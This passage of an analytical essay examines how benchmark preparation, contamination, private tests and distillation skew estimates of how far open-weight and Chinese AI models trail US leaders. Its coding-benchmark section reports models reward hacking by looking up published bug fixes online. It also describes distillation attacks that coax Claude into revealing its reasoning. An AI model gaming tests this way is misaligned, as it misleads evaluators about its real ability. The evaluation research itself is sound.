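
### Publishing the best of many attempts

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model to the voting site Arena, and luck shifts each version's rating by about five points in either direction. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about ten points too high. The top US rating has been rising by about 7.5 points a month, so ten points equals about 1.3 months of progress. New votes after the release would remove this advantage, unless the chosen version is better at pleasing voters.

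*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. Arena replied that any developer was free to test more versions. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had received about 30% between them. Developers can use this data to train models to do well on Arena, so in this respect the leading closed companies had an advantage over followers.

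Llama 4 is the best-known case of a follower's score that did not hold up. In April 2025 Meta announced that a version of Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1,417, which put it second on Arena. That version was experimental and tuned for conversation, and people could not download it. The downloadable model came 32nd when Arena tested it. Anyone comparing open-weight with closed models by the first rating would have concluded that open-weight developers had almost caught up. Arena later tightened its rules. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks.

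How a developer runs a test also affects the score. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) observed that, going by the scores published in one week of September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would be the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie did not believe this ranking because the companies had disclosed so little about the prompts, tools and number of attempts behind their scores.

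### Choosing which benchmarks to report

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of academic knowledge and mathematics. Indian models have their strongest results on these tests. The best models already score close to the maximum on them, which gave the leading developers a good reason to drop them. Cost and marketing are other possible reasons.

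Selective reporting can shorten a measured interval in two ways. If a follower reports only the tests it does best on, any index built from reported scores will overrate it. And if the leader has stopped reporting a test, there may be no record of when it first reached a given score, so the interval is measured from too late a date. Combining benchmarks by item response theory can't correct for a developer leaving out its bad results.

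### Only the difference counts

If preparation adds the same number of points to both models, the gap between them stays the same. What shortens the interval is the difference between the follower's inflation and the leader's, where inflation means the points by which a score exceeds what the model's general ability would give:

measured interval = true interval − (follower's inflation − leader's inflation) ÷ speed of the frontier

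For example, suppose preparation adds 5 ECI points to the follower's score and 2 to the leader's, while the frontier rises by 1.25 points a month. The measured interval is then (5 − 2) ÷ 1.25 = 2.4 months too short. A measured gap of 8 points, or 6.4 months, would really be 11 points, or 8.8 months. If the two gains were swapped, the measured interval would be 2.4 months too long. The gains are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how much preparation adds to either score on the ECI scale.

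The two inflation figures must be for the two models being compared. In a backward-looking interval, the follower's new model is matched with a leader's model that is several months old. So if inflation is growing everywhere, followers appear to catch up faster even when they and the leaders prepare equally hard at any given time. If the true gap is 8 points, the frontier really rises by 1.25 points a month, and inflation adds another 0.25 points a month to everyone's scores, the measured interval is 8 ÷ 1.5 = 5.3 months, while the true interval is 8 ÷ 1.25 = 6.4 months.

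Coding test scores have been inflating in roughly this way, though through cheating during the test rather than preparation before it. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes tests at the coding company Cursor in which models could often find the published fix for a bug online. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 91.2%, an apparent gain of 14.8 points. With internet access restricted and the project's history removed, they scored 76.1% and 82.0%, a gain of only 6.0 points. A follower that cheats as much as Opus 4.8 would have a large advantage over Opus 4.6 in any comparison with internet access on.

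### Do followers prepare more than leaders?

There are several reasons to think that followers prepare for public benchmarks more than leaders do. When a leader launches a model, it publishes a table of benchmark scores. A follower that launches six months later has had that time to prepare for the same tests, knowing that customers and journalists will look for them. A company with few customers also has less evidence of where its model fails at real work, so it has to rely more on benchmarks, and it needs good scores at launch to get noticed at all.

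Weaker models can also gain more from a leak. A model that already solves 95% of a test can gain at most five points from seeing the answers, while one that solves 60% can gain up to 40. If the same questions leak into both training sets, the follower's score could therefore rise more.

However, leading companies' models are contaminated too. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all recall details of this coding benchmark. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the task description and the correct fix. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model remembered it from the software's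 release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI tested only US models in this study, while Qin and colleagues tested only Chinese ones. They also used different methods, so we can't determine which country's models are more contaminated by comparing their results.

Keeping the questions private doesn't rule out training on them either. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend publishing a benchmark's design but keeping its questions secret, as with the SAT, the US college admission exam. But they note that anyone testing a model through its developer's service has to send the questions to the developer, who could store them and train on them. The risk is greater with closed models, because testers can run open-weight models on their own computers.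 If companies did train on these questions, private benchmarks would favour the closed leaders and make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

### Scores on new questions

The best way to measure score inflation is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see how far each model's score drops. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new school-mathematics questions. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The frontier models hardly dropped. That fits the idea that followers' scores were more inflated, but the best models could already solve nearly all such questions and had little to gain from memorising them. The GSM8K questions kept leaking, as ERNIE showed two years later by reciting most of them.

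The AIME, the US mathematics competition, allows a similar comparison because it sets new questions every year. The testing company Artificial Analysis ran seven Chinese and 12 Western models on the 2024 and 2025 papers. On average, the Chinese models scored 13.7 percentage points lower on the 2025 paper (a 21% drop from their 2024 score), and the Western models 4.5 points lower (a 10% drop). People did slightly better on the 2025 paper, so it wasn't harder for them.

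This is weak evidence that Chinese models were better prepared for the older questions. The difference between the two relative drops has a p-value of 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce one this large about one time in 11. The results also vary a lot within each group. MiniMax's model lost 23.7 points, while Alibaba's Qwen3 lost only 2.0, less than Claude Opus 4. Two other organizations tested models on the same papers and found much smaller differences. The relative drops were 19.4% for Chinese models and 15.6% for Western ones in tests by GAIR, a Chinese research group, and 11.2% and 10.8% in tests by the company Vals AI. Both samples included many weaker models, which adds noise, so they don't rule out a difference among the best models. In Artificial Analysis's scores, restricting the comparison to the top models reduces the difference between the relative drops only from 11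 percentage points to nine.

A newer comparison has only US models in it, but it does separate leaders from followers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced an earlier version of the company's coding benchmark with larger and more varied tasks. Here are the scores on both versions:

| Model | Old version | New version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
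| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The new tasks are harder, so every score should fall. Under the simple version of item response theory that CAISI uses, making a test harder by the same amount for every model would divide each model's odds of success by the same number. These scores are weighted marks rather than success rates, but treating them as success rates gives a rough check. The odds fell by a factor of about 1.5 for the two leaders and by 2.3 to 3.2 for the others.

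The followers' scores may have dropped more because those models were prepared for the old version, or because the new version separates strong from weak models more sharply. But sharper separation alone would not change the models' order, and SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third to last. It was either better prepared for the old tasks or unusually weak on the kinds of task that Cognition added. If preparation contributed to the drops, it probably inflated the followers' scores on the old version by at most about ten points more than the leaders', since the tasks also changed a lot.

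### What self-reported scores can tell us

SPAR found that US and Chinese developers overstate their scores equally, but this may not settle whether preparing for benchmarks shortens the measured interval between their models. In 194 cases where a developer and an independent tester ran the same model on the same benchmark, the average overstatement was five points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The difference between US and Chinese companies was not close to significant, with a p-value of 0.29 in the main presentation of the results and 0.13 in *Close, But How Close?*, the summary by the project's researcher, Donahue (2026).

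But this is a weak test of whether the two countries differ. Even if half of the cases came from each country, the margin of error on the difference would be about three points either way, given the uncertainty in the overall average, so Chinese companies could overstate their scores by two points more than US companies without the study detecting it. The overstatement also varies by benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Epoch AI found that developers' scores matched those from independent runs.

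More importantly, the study measures only part of the problem. If a model has memorised the answers to a test, its score is too high whether the developer or an independent tester runs it, so the difference between their scores is zero. SPAR's methods page, *How We Built This*, lists this among the study's limitations. The five-point difference can therefore come from choosing the best version or the most favourable test conditions, but not from leaked questions or look-alike tasks. It matters for indices that use developers' own scores, which make up half of the 353 scores SPAR took from Epoch's database.

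The evidence for a general difference between Chinese and US companies is therefore weak. Differences between individual companies are much clearer, as with Baidu and DeepSeek, or MiniMax and Alibaba. These can shorten the measured interval even without a general difference, because the interval ends when the first follower passes the leader's score, and a follower with an inflated score is more likely to be first. The same bias can affect leaders' records, but it matters more for whichever group has inflation that varies more between companies.

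Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent example of how hard it is to correct for benchmark preparation. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reported in October that the model had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, about seven weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6. Qin and colleagues then tested Kimi on MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Its success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by almost as much, from 75.8% to 62.5%. DeepSWE is one of the newer tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose to limit memorisation, so choosing recent tests may not be enough. But Qin and colleagues ran no US model on the altered tasks, and without a comparable figure for GPT-6 Astra, Kimi's 15.8-point drop can't be converted into months.

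## How much longer is the interval on tests the follower could not prepare for?

Converting a follower's drop on unfamiliar tasks into months requires giving the leader the same test. Two studies from May 2026 did this. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against US models on a suite that includes two held-out benchmarks and found it about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested two. The other study compared open-weight with closed models and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Preparation probably explains only part of these differences, because private tests also tend to be harder and to cover different subjects, and they sometimes favour the leader.

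### Two months or eight

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI rates V4 Pro 199 points below Opus 4.6 overall, so Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of solving a given task.

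V4 Pro kept up with the US models on well-known science and mathematics tests but fell far behind on the two held-out benchmarks. One is PortBench, CAISI's software test. The other is the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish the semi-private puzzles, but a few outside companies may have seen them.

| Benchmark | Subject | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
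|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software | Held-out | 44% | 60% | 78% |
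| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI ran GPQA Diamond itself and reproduced DeepSeek's score, so DeepSeek did not misreport its result on that test. yaroslavvb also gets a lag of only 2.2 months for V4 Pro from the Artificial Analysis index, which an independent company compiles. Most of the difference between DeepSeek's figure of two months and the figure of eight therefore comes from the choice of tests.

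But secrecy can't explain all six extra months, because most of CAISI's suite is public. CAISI gives equal weight to five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area, so the two held-out tests, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, together carry at most 30% of the weight. Some of the extra months come from public tests that DeepSeek left out of its report. V4 Pro was further behind GPT-5.5 on one of these, a set of cybersecurity challenges, than on the two held-out tests.

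Sampling error matters much less. CAISI's comparison implies that GPT-5 has about the same rating as V4 Pro. If so, the US frontier rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points either way would change the interval by about two weeks either way.

### Six months for GLM-5.2

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then 19 days old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the interval about six months.

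That overall comparison also covers mathematics and science, so it can't settle a claim about coding. PortBench is more relevant. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.6, released about four months before GLM-5.2, had scored 60% in CAISI's earlier test, so GLM-5.2 was still 18 points behind a model about four months older. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, GLM-5.2 scored half a point higher than Opus 4.8.

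CAISI's estimate of how far Chinese models trailed US ones fell from eight months in May to six in July, but the set of tests changed in between, so the drop may not mean that Chinese models were catching up. The July results include no scores for ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and they include a new cybersecurity test. On PortBench, the one held-out test in both assessments, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro.

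### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

The other main measurement compares open-weight with closed models and separates public from private tests more cleanly. In *How far behind are open models?*, Ihle (2026) collected results from nine public and eight private benchmarks. The public ones include GPQA Diamond, MMLU and Terminal-Bench. The private ones include Epoch AI's FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that Ihle runs.

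The study uses the threshold method, with thresholds at every five percentage points on most benchmarks. If an untested model would probably have crossed a threshold much earlier, the study drops the interval. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and Ihle overruled some of them, each time to keep an interval that Claude had rejected. When the same two models mark several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair counts only once. That leaves about 110 intervals.

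As of May 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives almost the same results from July 2024 onwards. Before that, the Chinese models were further behind.

These figures can overstate how far behind the newest open-weight model is, because the study credits each release with every interval it ends, including those for low scores that no earlier open-weight model had reached. Kimi K2.5, for example, ended an interval of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, although it was less than ten months behind. A rule based only on each follower's own score would give shorter intervals. The effect is probably stronger on private benchmarks, because their owners test open-weight models less often, so one release is more likely to end several intervals at once. According to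 a reader's comment on the study, METR had not tested a Chinese model since Kimi K2 in November 2025.

The study also found that the intervals were shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since. The trend is essentially the same on the public and private benchmarks. Ihle takes this as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real, because the two sets share no benchmarks.

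The two sets share some models, though. R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months on several benchmarks, so one strong release can create a low point in both curves. The early part of the trend is also less reliable, because developers reported some of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves. Even so, neither set shows intervals shrinking after January 2025. If the gap between how heavily followers and leaders prepared for public tests had kept widening, the private intervals should have grown faster than the public ones. The shared trend suggests that preparation shortened the public intervals by a fairly steady amount.

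### Unseen tasks or harder ones?

Private benchmarks tend to be newer and harder than public ones, so a follower could do worse on them even if it hadn't prepared for the public ones. Many of the public tests no longer distinguish between good models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model, scored 87% on GPQA Diamond and at least 90% on all three mathematics contests in CAISI's tests, although its overall rating is 511 points below GPT-5.5's. A V4 Pro score close to GPT-5.5's on such tests is therefore weak evidence about either preparation or general ability.

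A comparison within one subject is more informative. SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, and GPT-5.5 finds them about equally hard. These are the scores from CAISI's two assessments:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
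| Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 34 |

The two Chinese models score at least 30 points lower on PortBench, the held-out test, than on SWE-Bench Verified, the public one. This is what we would expect if their developers had prepared for the public test, but GPT-5.4 mini also drops by at least 30 points. Either OpenAI's small model had the same unfair help, which is possible because SWE-Bench Verified tasks have leaked widely, or PortBench separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. Anthropic's models also weaken the case that only followers have inflated scores. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the public score rose by eight points and the held-out score by about one.

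A test that separates models more sharply can't by itself lengthen the interval in months. If one test gives twice as many points to every difference in ability as another, the follower is twice as many points behind, but the frontier also gains twice as many points a month, so the interval stays the same.

On ARC-AGI-2, the gap in points can be a misleading guide to the gap in time. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 points, but US models were improving so fast on this test that V4 Pro's score was close to the best from November 2025, only five months earlier. Ihle agreed with a reader's estimate that V4 Pro would end intervals of about five months at the higher thresholds and eight or nine at the lower ones. These figures are rough because CAISI and the ARC Prize Foundation calculate scores differently.

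Differences in subject are harder to dismiss, because they do affect the length of the interval. If open-weight models are especially weak at abstract reasoning, and the private benchmarks test more of it, the intervals on those benchmarks will be longer even if no developer has prepared for any of the tests. In Ihle's data the reasoning benchmarks have the longest intervals, and all three of them are private, so the effects of subject and secrecy can't be separated. Interconnects also says open-weight models are very far behind on ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML. It presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading US companies do, but rejects this as the sole explanation for their results.

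Private tests do not always show a much longer interval. The company Vals AI uses private datasets written by experts in finance, law, tax, healthcare and coding, and runs each benchmark the same way for every model. The investment firm Gradient notes that Kimi K3 came third on the Vals index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, so the interval on this index is under two months. Kimi K3 came out after both May studies and may be a stronger follower than the models in them. It may also be unusually good at the kinds of office work that Vals AI tests.

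### A government agency testing its rivals' models

CAISI is part of the government of the US, the leading country. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes it as a key part of NIST's efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and a White House plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. An agency with that job might prefer tests on which US models do well, which would make China's lag look longer than it is.

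CAISI committed to its test suite before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it couldn't have used those results to pick the tests. Its chart contrasting DeepSeek's tests with its own shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, but the eight-month estimate uses the whole suite. The suite could still favor US models, because CAISI had already tested earlier DeepSeek models and may have known roughly where they were weak.

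CAISI's testing conditions helped the followers in some ways. It used the settings that the Chinese developers recommended. In the July assessment it also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. But CAISI helped the US models too, by switching off some of their safeguards so that they would refuse fewer tasks. Customers get those models with the safeguards on, so they may see a smaller difference from the Chinese models, though probably not on tasks as harmless as translating a program.

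The best evidence against a large bias is that outside measurements broadly agree with CAISI's. The Epoch Capabilities Index also places GLM-5.2 close to GPT-5.2, and its interval of 6.9 months is slightly longer than CAISI's six. Ihle's private benchmarks, which use none of CAISI's results, put open-weight models eight to ten months behind.

Outsiders still can't check PortBench, so they can't tell whether its tasks happen to suit US models, for example because of the programming languages it uses. In May 2026 CAISI promised to publish a detailed description, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments. The ban can't have been complete, since the GLM-5.2 assessment came out in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also came out that month, but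 it covers only cybersecurity and gives no PortBench score.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the agency had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. None of this affects tests CAISI ran in the spring, but it makes an independent check of PortBench less likely.

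### Outside hosts

Owners of private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to Chinese developers, so they often test open-weight models on the servers of other companies that promise not to keep any data. According to Ihle, the testers behind WeirdML, FrontierMath and METR's time horizons all use outside hosts for this reason. These hosts sometimes run a model slightly wrong, which lowers its scores. Any such error makes open-weight models look further behind, mostly on private tests, so it exaggerates how much longer the interval is on private tests than on public ones.

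CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models on servers it controlled. It also reproduced the developers' scores on GPQA Diamond for both models and on a 2026 mathematics contest for GLM-5.2, which makes a serious error in its set-up unlikely.

But in those tests a model answers each question once. In PortBench a model works through many steps, writing files and running programs, and a small fault in how the software handles those steps could lower its score without showing up on GPQA Diamond. CAISI also gave every model the same limit on how much text it could read and write. If a follower needs more attempts to finish a program, the limit lowers its score more than the leader's. Both problems would make the interval too long, though nobody has measured by how much.

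### Private from whom?

Leaders have had better access than followers to some of the "private" tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC puzzles are sent to closed models through their developers' own services, but to open-weight models through outside hosts. Any training by leaders on these questions would lengthen the measured interval.

PortBench has the same weakness. CAISI used cloud services to reach the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but it did not have to send any tasks to DeepSeek or Z.ai. There is no evidence that a US company trained on the tasks, and seeing a task is less useful than seeing the hidden tests that grade it. Still, CAISI's description of PortBench as uncontaminated depends partly on trusting those services. Among the private tests in Ihle's study, WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons have the cleanest records, because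 a single independent group runs each one and the study found no case of leaders getting special access.

Keeping a test secret also doesn't stop developers from practising on similar tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the ARC Prize contest solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025 and 91% in 2026. Four teams passed 85%, and all the winning programs are open source. These were contest entries rather than general-purpose models, but they show that people can build for a secret test once they know what kind of task it contains. Ihle speculates that followers do more of this than leaders, who have more customers and more varied data to learn from. If so, even the intervals on private tests are too short. Unlike the problems with hosting and access, this would make the true correction larger than the measured difference.

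### Lucky firsts

Closed models also get more chances to pass a threshold early by luck, because testers usually run more of them. As a rough calculation, suppose testers run ten equally able closed models and three equally able open-weight models, and chance moves each score by about four points, roughly the margin CAISI gives for Opus 4.8 on PortBench. The highest closed score will be about six points too high on average, and the highest open-weight score about three and a half. If the frontier gains five points a month on that test, the difference lengthens the interval by about half a month.

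This affects public tests too, so only part of that half month can contribute to the difference between private and public intervals. The effect may be larger on private benchmarks when they have fewer questions or test fewer open-weight models than public ones. It is smaller for CAISI's overall ratings, which combine results from many tests, but CAISI's trend lines still pass through the models that set records.

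### How many months to add

Taking the middle of Ihle's ranges, the private interval is four months longer than the public one. The ends of the ranges allow anything from two months to six. For individual models, the differences vary even more:

| Follower | Interval on widely used tests | Interval on a suite with held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months (DeepSeek's tests and Artificial Analysis) | About 8 months (CAISI) |
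| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (Artificial Analysis) | About 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months (Artificial Analysis) | Under 2 months (Vals AI) |

Four months is probably somewhat too much to add for preparation alone, because leaders' access to questions, outside hosting and lucky first scores also lengthen the private intervals. The public intervals may also be too short because of self-reported scores, which have little to do with secrecy. In Ihle's data, every score that marks an open-weight model's first crossing on Humanity's Last Exam is self-reported. Differences in subject could account for another month or two in either direction. Practice on tasks that resemble private tests would justify a larger correction, but no one has measured it.

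Adding about three months is a reasonable correction for an open-weight lag measured on public tests, though anything from almost nothing to six months is plausible. With three months added, Ihle's interval of four to six months on public tests would become seven to nine. The evidence suggests a similar correction for the lag of Chinese models behind US ones, but that evidence comes largely from the same few models and from one government agency.

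The three-month correction does not apply in full to every published figure. CAISI's eight-month estimate already reflects its held-out tests, so adding three months would correct for the same problem twice. The Epoch Capabilities Index includes some private benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, so its four-month average for open-weight models needs a correction of less than three months.

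## How much of the catching up comes from the leader's own outputs?

Some of the ability behind a follower's score may come from the leader, even when the score holds up on private tests. Anyone who can use the leader's model can collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, a US official says Washington sees large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks distillation gains followers a few months in particular subjects.

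An ability gained by distillation is real, unlike an inflated benchmark score. A model that learned to find software flaws from another model's outputs can still find them. The measured interval therefore needs no correction for distillation when it is used to judge how soon an ability spreads. But it understates how long the follower would have needed without the leader's model. The size of that understatement depends on what distillation saves, which nobody has measured directly for a frontier model.

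### From prompts to a trained model

A company that wants to distil a rival's model (the teacher) into its own (the student) starts by writing prompts, the questions and tasks it will send to the teacher. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that this is now often the hardest part. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells its model Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Such a request looks ordinary unless tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

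The company then collects the teacher's answers and, if it can, the reasoning behind them. Lambert says answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on. Leading companies usually hide their models' reasoning, so distillers look for ways around this. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek showed Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that could have produced them.

The next step is to filter the outputs. A program can check many answers in mathematics and coding, and another model can score the rest. AsiaOne describes a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.

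The student trains on the teacher's text that passes the filter, learning to predict it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks up the teacher's manner along with its skills, which is why some Chinese models say they are Claude.

For the strongest models, a long stage of reinforcement learning follows. The teacher is much less useful here because the student has to learn from its own attempts rather than the teacher's. The teacher can still grade those attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude that way. But Lambert and Brand note in *Open models recap* that a large training run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts. Having the best closed models grade them all would be very slow and extremely expensive.

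### Text, probabilities and ideas

Distillation originally meant something narrower. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a student to match the probabilities that its teacher gave to every possible output. For a language model, suppose the teacher gives token v the probability q(v) at some point in a text, and the student gives it p(v). The original method makes this quantity as small as possible:

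−Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v

A company that sees only the teacher's text has to minimise −log p(y) instead, where y is the one token the teacher wrote. Averaged over many samples, the two methods give the same result, but each example carries much less information. If the teacher gives one next step in a proof a 70% chance and another 20%, the first method teaches the student about both steps at once, while the second shows it only the step the teacher happened to take.

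Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that followers can't use the original distillation method on closed models because the developers don't give customers the full output probabilities. Followers can still use the method when the teacher is an open-weight model.

A follower can also copy the leader's ideas without using its outputs, and the leader can't stop this by closing accounts. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's program scored about 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2.

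### From style to ability

Early attempts at distillation mostly copied the leader's style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and coding, the models closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks the training examples covered heavily. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models.

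By January 2025 the results looked very different. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples come to about 4 billion tokens, some 27 times as much as the largest set in the 2023 study. Epoch AI lists the results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
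|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Every AIME answer is a whole number that is either right or wrong, so style can't explain these scores. The base models were better than those of 2023, and the training examples included long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI describes the method as training on R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on the written examples, so the result is more relevant to followers of closed models, who get only text.

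The 2023 conclusion about base models still holds to some extent, since training on the same R1 outputs helped small models much less. The difference varied by test. The smallest model reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on the AIME. Its raw score on GPQA makes it look closer to R1 than it was, because guessing among four options earns 25%. Its advantage over guessing was about a fifth of R1's, while the 32-billion-parameter model's was four fifths.

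DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a long run of reinforcement learning and no teacher. It scored 47.0% on the AIME, far below the distilled version's 72.6%, so a model of that size gained much more from a good teacher than from its own trial and error. But somebody had to build the teacher first, and R1 got its reasoning ability largely through reinforcement learning.

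### How much computing does it save?

Distillation lets a company with few chips use work that a richer company's chips have already done. This matters a lot when comparing China with the US, because export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. According to Interconnects, getting around a ban on using a model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much training compute distillation saves. In the R1 experiment, distillation cut the compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of 100 or more on MATH. Such a large difference suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability, so Epoch looked for cases where a model had kept most of its abilities across many subjects.

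One of Epoch's cases is Olmo 3, a fully open model from the US institute Ai2, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Epoch's other case is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5 mini's only about 56% of the time.

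That 56% is weaker evidence than it looks. The best US model led the best Chinese one by the same margin on Arena in March 2026, when China was months behind by other measures. Voters may not notice much of what a smaller model lacks, and Epoch notes that the mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual recall.

Epoch concludes, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Some followers have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, so distillation would reduce that disadvantage but not remove it.

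A saving in compute can be turned into time if we know how fast the follower is improving. Call its computing power, multiplied by how efficiently it uses it, its effective compute. Then

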